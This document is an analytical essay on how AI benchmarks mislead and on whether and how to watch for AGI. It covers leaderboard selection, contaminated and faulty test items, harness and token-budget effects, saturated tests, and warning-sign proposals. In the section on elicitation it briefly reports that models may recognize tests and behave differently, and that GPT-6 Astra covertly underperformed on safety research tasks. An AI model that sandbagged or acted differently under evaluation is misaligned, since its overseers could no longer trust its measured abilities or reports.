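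To test whether repeated submissions can raise a model's best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the highest of several scores.

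The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of the time. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

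LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone, since more votes reduce the noise. But real versions of a model differ from each other. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well enough in Cohere's own tests to be candidates for release, and they scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best models, and it is good for someone who wants to know which chatbot people prefer. However, a company that picks a model this way may be choosing the one that best suits the Arena's voters, and appealing to those voters is a much narrower quality than general ability.

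Access to the site's data may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the Arena's contests. When they raised the Arena's share of a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. The result still shows that a large gain on one test may not carry over to others.

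LMArena said that every company may test multiple versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in after the release.

Even without a leaderboard, a company can report selectively by running a model with several harnesses or on dozens of benchmarks and advertising the best results. ARC Prize avoided this with GPT-6 Astra by publishing the model's scores from both harnesses.

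### An exam made of questions that models failed

By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on many popular tests of knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test in response. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, on subjects such as ancient inscriptions and hummingbird anatomy. The organizers first tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer.

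The first scores were low by design, because the organizers had removed the questions that models got right. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%. These results showed that hard questions still existed, but not how models would do on a typical expert question.

The filter also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 80% of both the sound and the faulty questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because the model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam.

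Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam may be wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse relied partly on its own AI agent, so its figures may contain errors too, and they don't cover mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam.

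A very high score is suspicious when some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. If 30% of the official answers in a subject are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer should score about 70%. A model that scores 90% must be giving many of the wrong official answers, perhaps because it has seen them.

Scores did rise quickly, and by January 2026 the best was 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Lucky guesses can't explain this, since a model that guessed would score only about 20% even if every question had five options. Riemer and Peter conclude that models had only become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. But models also became better at many other things that year, including long programming tasks, so at least part of the rise probably came from broader improvement, though the exam score alone can't show how much.

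Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, and often nobody knows the answer. Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's organizers, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives general knowledge and mathematics together only 20 of its 100 points.

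### Why five passes can count as one

Since a single test can mislead, evaluators can require several, but this works well only if the tests can go wrong for different reasons.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. Suppose also that a generally intelligent system always passes a certain test, while any other system passes it one time in five. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance to 36%. If the system passes five such tests and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if all five tests have the same flaw, a system that passes one because of the flaw will pass the rest too, so the chance stays at 36%.

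ERNIE scored 100% on the programming problems in HumanEval, 98.6% on the science questions in OpenBookQA and 91.2% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Without credit for leaked items, the scores fall to 3.7%, 14.2% and 17.2%. Most of the model's apparent breadth could have come from a single cause, the presence of the tests in its training data.

Tests can also share a flaw when nothing has leaked. Desai and colleagues examined why some benchmarks rank models alike, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, had about twice as much effect on how alike the rankings were as a shared subject. For example, if an AI judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, five benchmarks that use it may all reward that habit.

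Badly written questions can have a similar effect. *BenchMarker* (2026) examines 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and finds writing errors in all kinds of questions, though fewer in those teachers wrote for students. Removing questions with writing errors changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random, but removing questions that were contaminated or open to shortcuts did not. A flaw can therefore be common without affecting which model comes first.

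High scores are better evidence of general ability when the tests have little in common. Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's games but did much worse at Epoch AI's office work. Passing the office-work test would have added much more evidence of general ability than another near-perfect score on a set of puzzles.

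## Why can tests miss ability that is there?

How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable system would fail the same test, so a failure isn't necessarily more conclusive than a pass, even though a system that can do something should be able to show it. The formula for updating the odds after a pass also works after a failure, with failure rates in place of pass rates.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can rebuild an old piece of software, and suppose a model without this ability would always fail the test. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 5%. If the evaluator provides such poor tools that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 38%. How much a failure shows therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator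 makes to bring out a model's best performance.

### The same model at 42% and 78%

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, and must install the software they depend on, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind the benchmark ran many models with its own harness, CORE-Agent, to compare them on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that the model had scored 78% with this harness. The higher-scoring run cost $87 on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, compared with more than $150 for the runs that scored 42%.

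| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 when both used CORE-Agent, so someone who saw only those results could have concluded that progress had stalled. Its score almost doubled when it used Claude Code instead. The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

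Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. Some tasks penalized tiny rounding differences or accepted only one of several reasonable answers, and one needed a dataset that was no longer online. After the team checked the answers by hand and dropped the impossible task, Opus 4.5's score rose to 95%.

Nobody had noticed most of these mistakes when the best agents scored about 20%. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, they can account for at most 10 of the 80 failures of a model that scores 20%, but up to 10 of the 20 failures of a model that scores 80%. The last few tasks that a strong model fails are therefore the most worth checking by hand.

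A different harness doesn't always help. METR tried Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant difference, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. In one task described in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. METR also warns that it gave every harness the same token budget, which may have been too small for Claude Code.

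An evaluator looking for hidden ability should therefore try several harnesses and take the best result. This carries the same risk of a lucky score as submitting many versions of a model to Chatbot Arena, so the evaluator should rerun the best harness before trusting its score.

### How long to let a model try

Most evaluations also limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, and so how long it can keep working. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with much higher token limits than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In half of the attempts, the researchers told them whether each answer was right.

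| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

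Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are both usually run with small token budgets. When given more tokens, models did much better on Humanity's Last Exam but not on HealthBench. Evaluators have to try a larger budget to find out whether the usual one is too small for a given test.

The two large gains probably overstate what models would do in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later changed its answer, so submitting more answers could by itself raise the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether answers were right and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its average gain is very uncertain.

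The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's summary of its research on computing budgets, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is far more than the table shows, mainly because the summary measures the gain from a starting budget of 1 million tokens, while published evaluations of those benchmarks often allow several times as many.

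A low token limit can hide a model's ability, especially on long tasks. On cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizon over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

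If a model's score is still rising when its tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what it can do. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, though another harness might raise it.

Better tools and larger budgets help only if a model's behavior in a test reflects its ability. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. They may also perform below their ability, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026).

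### When every top model passes

A test can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it, so the main problem with a saturated test is that it no longer provides that bound. A model that fails most two-hour tasks under good conditions is unlikely to manage a two-week project. But if it passes them all, its score would be the same whether the project was easy for it or far out of reach.

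Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of METR's tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this made it impossible to know whether the apparent acceleration of AI progress in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

AISI had the same problem with its cybersecurity tasks. It reported that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. The limit made the models look less capable than they were, but it let AISI compare them.

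In early 2026, people who evaluate models began to argue that they were running out of benchmarks that could put an upper bound on a model's abilities. AI companies rely on such bounds because they justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out some dangerous abilities in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said it could not. Such a survey is weaker evidence than a test the model fails, because outsiders can't check the researchers' judgments and the company has an interest in the answer.

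Evaluators can build harder tests, but the human baselines are expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and has two people do each one. That is 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $960,000 at $300 an hour, not counting task design. This difficulty already affects METR's existing set, which has measured human times for only five of its longest tasks. The work also takes months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

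Running the models costs much less. AISI reports an average of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. But each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so gaining the last few points on a hard test can require a very large budget.

The argument included a prediction that, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027. Most results since then fit the prediction. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and achieved a near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

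Some kinds of test are still hard enough to measure further progress. The best models met only 65% of the criteria in Epoch AI's office tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests testing models on very long software projects and on card games such as Magic: The Gathering, in which a player could improve over a series of games.

The shortage of upper bounds is also less serious for AGI than for dangerous abilities. To show that a model can't carry out a particular cyberattack, an evaluator has to test that skill. But lacking any one important ability is enough to rule a system out under a strict definition of AGI such as Hendrycks and colleagues', however many other tests it has saturated. The system must still fail under good elicitation, though, and under looser definitions a single gap isn't enough.

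### Moving the goalposts

People often accuse critics of AI of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever a machine passes a test, that the test never required intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes a friend of the author who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once machines have an ability, people dismiss it as mechanical to keep humans special. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

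Some tests really were flawed, so a list of abandoned tests is not enough to show that critics unfairly raise the standard after machines meet it. A useful rule is that critics may raise the standard then only if they gave their reason beforehand or have evidence, beyond the machine's passing, that the test was flawed.

Several changes satisfy this rule. OpenAI had a good reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified because models could recite the official fixes. The Turing test lost value as a test of intelligence partly because interrogators mostly made small talk and judged style. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, but this doesn't show that people play chess without thinking.

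Suppose a critic says in 2024 that only a mind with real understanding could write a short story worth publishing. In 2026 a model writes one, and the critic replies that short stories just follow formulas. That reply is a retreat if the only new fact is that a machine wrote the story, but it is a fair revision if the critic can show that the model copied its plot from a story in its training data.

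The CORE-Bench team held back a second set of papers in advance, to use once an agent scored above 80%, so nobody could accuse it of inventing a new requirement when Opus 4.5 passed that mark. ARC Prize also meets the rule, since it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, although some of its other statements were less careful.

A success is still some evidence even when the reason for discounting it was given beforehand. If failing a test lowers the chance that a system is AGI, passing it must raise that chance at least slightly. Some critics say that a failure shows a system isn't AGI but a pass is no evidence that it is, which, taken literally, is a mistake in probability. Suppose the chance is 2% before the test, any AGI would pass, and half of all other systems would too. A failure lowers the chance to zero, and a pass raises it to about 4%. If 90% of other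 systems would pass, a pass raises it only to about 2.2%, so a critic can reasonably call a pass weak evidence.

### A forecast that relied on a score of 3%

One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in the spring of 2025, while ordinary people averaged 60%. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that this was clear evidence that AI was far from human-level general intelligence. Bouchard expected models to be only somewhat better in two years, and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard over any other benchmark for measuring progress toward AGI.

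In November, Bouchard (2025) wrote in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 was well under 1 in 1,000. Later that month, Bouchard also put the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon rose. In December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. According to ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% the following July, and GPT-6.2 now has 95.8%. The low scores are therefore out of date as evidence, and the prediction of slow improvement failed on the measure Bouchard had chosen. In November 2025, Bouchard also asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

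Other parts of the case have held up better. It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2032 and 2034. Bouchard wrote in the original post that solving ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system was AGI, so continuing to deny that current models are AGI is consistent with that post.

Bouchard's main argument in November was that AI learns too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar practiced the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years, more than 2,500 times what a professional player needs, by Bouchard's calculation. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this argument because it learned new games in fewer moves than most people, but they don't refute it because the scores don't count any practice Astra had during training.

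By then Bouchard was also calling benchmarks "a bad measure of AGI progress" and recommending evidence from real-world use instead. This set aside the measure that would soon have counted against the forecast. Bouchard wasn't abandoning a standard that models had already met, though, since they had not yet passed ARC-AGI-2.

The weakest part of the forecast is its confidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument about slow learning is wrong, and a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2034 if it is. That alone makes the chance of AGI by then 1 in 1,000, five times the limit Bouchard set.

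## Why watch for general intelligence if the tests are unreliable?

People often act on poor evidence when a mistake could be costly. A doctor may order a scan after a blood test that usually turns out to be a false positive, because the scan is cheap compared with missing a cancer. The argument for watching for AGI has the same form:

1. AI may become generally intelligent, and this may cause severe harm.
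2. Preparing takes time, so an early warning would reduce the harm.
3. Watching costs very little compared with the harm a warning could avert.
4. Watching is therefore worthwhile, even if AGI is unlikely and the tests are poor.

A warning averts harm only if someone acts on it, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even a free test would be useless to a government that would do the same thing whatever the result.

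Governments also risk acting at the wrong time, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early on the risks of AI may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Listening for a signal

AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik make the case for watching for AGI in one of the three essays in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They use the term to mean systems that can do any intellectual task a human can, and they admit that many scientists think current methods won't lead to it. But given the risks, they argue that "if there is even a small likelihood of it occurring," researchers must make a serious effort to define AGI, detect it and prepare to deal with it safely.

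Their model is SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested how to listen for messages from other civilizations without knowing whether any existed. Researchers settled on narrowband radio signals, which they think only intelligent life would produce. If a telescope picks up a candidate, experts check the type of signal and whether it repeats, and other facilities try to confirm it. Nobody has found a signal so far, but SETI has protocols that call for validation, openness and international cooperation after a detection.

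Begoli and Sadovnik want the same three stages for AGI. Researchers would first agree on what "general" and "intelligence" mean, and on how both relate to consciousness. They would then measure several dimensions of intelligence, with IQ tests as a baseline for one of them and other tests for creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behavior. Finally, international protocols would cover how to contain an AGI and whether it has rights. Begoli and Sadovnik expect human tests to be inadequate, because a machine could score very high on an IQ test but fail much simpler tasks, or have abilities that no human test covers.

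They also say the analogy between detecting AGI and detecting aliens is imperfect. People will make AGI themselves and will probably see it emerge slowly, so detecting it could take years or decades, whereas nobody controls whether aliens exist, and contact could come without warning.

Another difference makes watching for AGI harder. AI developers know which tests people watch and can train their models on similar material, whereas a distant radio source doesn't change its signal to suit the telescope. A high score therefore has more possible explanations than a narrowband signal does.

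### An institute proposed by a skeptic

Omaar (2023), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, uses aliens to argue the opposite, that a danger can be possible without being probable enough to justify restrictions. *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion* responds to a 2023 statement, signed by a group of AI industry leaders and researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It notes that many astronomers think intelligent aliens may exist, and that Stephen Hawking warned they might come to conquer, yet no government restricts spacecraft for fear of meeting them.

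Daniel Castro, also of the center, accepts the comparison but draws a more constructive conclusion from it. In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, he calls both dangers hypothetical, unprovable and potentially catastrophic. He worries that frightened governments will hold back useful AI, and he opposes two popular models for international oversight. He argues that a panel like the one on climate change would have too little settled science to summarize, that an agency like the one for atomic energy would treat AI like a nuclear weapon, and that both would be managing AGI before anyone knew whether it was possible.

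Castro proposes a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, modeled on the SETI Institute, which was founded in 1984 with money from NASA and private donors. It would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, how to test for them, what levels of AGI to distinguish and what researchers should do if they find it. Companies and universities could volunteer to report their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid theirs. He thinks that rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on at least this, as scientists cooperated in the search for aliens during the Cold War.

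Castro does not name any point where the SETI analogy fails, but he says the institute would not replace safety research on existing models or the regulation of products such as self-driving cars. He also warns that the search could go on for a very long time, and recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

His proposal shows that the argument for watching doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI is a mirage can still want a credible body to say that it hasn't arrived, because that would help prevent unnecessary restrictions.

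### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that it would be a mistake to wait for a clear sign. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

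Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they all see other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. There may be warning signs, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, the result may be progress toward AGI, or the task may have been easier than people thought. Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue's victory mostly taught people that chess was easy, while DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go, used more general methods.

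Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These two cases are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because they are famous for being surprises and don't show how often experts were right that a technology was far off.

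His better evidence comes from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other named scores of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. A few months later, a new result on the schemas reached about 70%. If the panel could hardly say what AI would be unable to do in two years, its confidence about the following decades was hard to justify.

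The reaction to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fits his prediction, since OpenAI's president and the makers of the test disagreed about what the score meant. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* finds the same pattern in earlier proposed signs. AI played chess and Go, created art and passed a Turing test, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) disputes Yudkowsky's account of how people escape danger. Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

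She argues that people usually act on a danger because evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking up early. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. Events since 2017 support her. Industry leaders signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and the countries at that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series of reports that Bengio and colleagues write. Neither step required agreement that a particular system was a sign of AGI. But signing a statement or commissioning a report is much easier than taking costly precautions, so Yudkowsky could still be right about such precautions.

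A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that alarms are rare but thinks this is bad. A mechanism that lets everyone know that everyone else knows is expensive, so it won't exist unless someone pays to build it. This supports creating an institute like Castro's, which could announce in advance which results would count as a warning. The institute would also need to tell people what to do when a warning came. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have had fire drills since childhood.

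### Canaries that died out of order

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four "canaries" for AI in MIT Technology Review, as *New article from Oren Etzioni* reports. He thought human-level AI was far off, and that these four developments would show it was getting closer. The name comes from the canaries miners used to take underground because bad air would kill the birds before it killed the miners. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about...”* reprints the article with a critic's objections.

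One canary, or warning sign, was a limited Turing test in which an assistant such as Alexa holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so this warning sign has appeared.

Self-driving cars are a harder case because Etzioni required human-level driving. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo's analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. They are safer than people on average but still make mistakes in unusual situations, which is the weakness Etzioni had in mind.

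His AI doctor would interview patients, consult colleagues and deal with complications across most of medicine. Regulators allow current systems to do far less. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI can prescribe acne treatments from a short list. The best models may be able to do more than regulators allow.

The last canary, or warning sign, was a system that formulates its own learning problems, like a student driver who notices trouble with parallel parking and decides to practice it. Astra did something like this on a small scale when it worked out the goals of unfamiliar games. People still set the research priorities for OpenAI's automated intern, so this warning sign has appeared at most in part.

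Etzioni expected the canaries to die before AI passed the full Turing test, which he regarded as a sign that human-level AI had already arrived. But GPT-4.5 passed a standard version of the test in 2025, and one of his canaries, the AI doctor, still doesn't exist. His list was a reasonable guess about which abilities were hard, but he got the order wrong, and a canary is only useful as a warning if it dies first.

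Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, skeptics would still point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, at least by ordinary standards. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a solution to a major problem in theoretical computer science, and an internal Anthropic model found the core algorithm without human input. People who doubt AGI is close now have to point to other gaps, such as learning on the job.

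### Mapping the milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts from several fields list the milestones on the way to some event. They draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. The warning signs, or canaries, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and those that lie on the only route to something important.

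To illustrate this, they used interviews with 25 experts about what current methods lacked. Their target was AI at the level of an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They drew the map themselves, without the group discussion their method calls for, and describe it as far from definitive. It gave them three candidates:

- **Variable binding** means representing the parts of a situation separately, so that a system can apply the same rule to different things. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this would underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts. Language models are now excellent at grammar and mathematics. Either they have acquired variable binding or they found a way around it, and test scores can't show which.
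- **Flexible memory** means storing knowledge, reusing it and revising it, which should allow a system to keep learning. This has appeared only in part. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, but keeping a record during a game is a long way from learning a job over several months.
- **Positing unobservables** means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Astra's ability to infer hidden rules and goals in ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that this one has appeared, at least in simple settings.

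Canaries defined by how a system works inside are hard to check from outside. Etzioni's canaries are easier to observe, but they depend on things other than ability, such as whether a regulator allows a robot to practice medicine.

A dead canary also leaves an uncertain amount of time to prepare. Etzioni wrote that there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic replies that Etzioni's canaries were supposed to die when human-level AI was fairly close, and that preparing might take many years. In Etzioni's favor, *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes that developers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem to get self-driving cars and AI doctors working. But those solutions might not work for a much more capable system.

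### When a poor test is worth using

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if a system turned out to be AGI. If p is the probability that it is, the precaution averts p × L on average. It pays when this is more than it costs:

p > C ÷ L

L must be an average that includes the cases where AGI does no harm. For example, if delaying a model's release for more safety work costs $10 million and would avert an average loss of $100 million, the threshold is 10%.

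Suppose the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the model is AGI. That is below the threshold, so without more evidence they should release it. They have a test that 90% of AGI systems pass, but 30% of other systems pass it too. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be AGI, and 45 of those would pass. Of the other 950, 285 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 45 in 330 chance of being AGI, or about 14%. Of the 670 that fail, 5 would be AGI, which is less than 1%.

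Most models that pass the test are not AGI, but evaluators should still delay a model that passes and release one that fails. Releasing every model without testing would cause an expected loss of $5 million per model. With the test, evaluators would delay 33% of models and release the 0.5% that are AGI but fail. Averaged over all models, the delays would cost $3.3 million and the missed AGI $0.5 million, for a total of $3.8 million. The test is therefore worth using if it costs less than $1.2 million per model.

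Other numbers can make the same kind of test useless. The table keeps the 10% threshold and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 0.7% | Delay only after a pass |
| Prior chance of 1% | 3% | 0.1% | Release either way |
| Prior chance of 20% | 43% | 3% | Delay unless the model fails |
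| Test catches only 60% of true cases | 10% (just under) | 3% | Release either way |
| False alarm rate of 50% | 9% | 1% | Release either way |
| False alarm rate of 10% | 32% | 0.6% | Delay only after a pass |

With a prior of 20%, the evaluators would delay the model without a test, so the test is useful because they have a reason not to delay if the model fails it. A skeptic like Castro might care most about this benefit.

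The value of watching depends on the stakes as much as on the test. If the average loss were $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the evaluators should delay the model even if it failed the test. Watching would then be pointless, because no result could change the decision. Anyone who thinks the loss could be enormous should therefore take the precaution now, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in 30 years and people start preparing at once.

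But precautions have different costs. Drafting an emergency plan for $100,000 might be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, so it need not wait for a test. Withdrawing a product that earns $50 million might be worthwhile only at a probability of 50%, which this test could never establish by itself. A poor test is most useful for deciding on precautions with costs between these two.

A late warning also raises the probability needed to justify the precaution. If the warning comes in time to avert only a third of the $100 million loss, the precaution pays only above 30%, so a pass that puts the probability at 14% is no longer enough. The signs therefore need to appear well before the harm, and a test that detects AGI only once it is in wide use would be much less valuable than these figures suggest.

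Nobody knows the tests' real error rates. Researchers can't measure how often a test detects AGI because there are no systems that everyone agrees are AGI. They can better estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on systems that almost everyone agrees fall short. Evaluators can at least check whether reasonable changes to their estimates would change their decision.

### Pascal's wager

Etzioni objects that an argument from small probabilities and huge losses "can be used to justify just about anything." He compares it with Blaise Pascal's argument that people should live as Christians because the alternative might be eternal hell. An equally improbable god might send people to hell *for* being Christians, so the argument supports contradictory conclusions.

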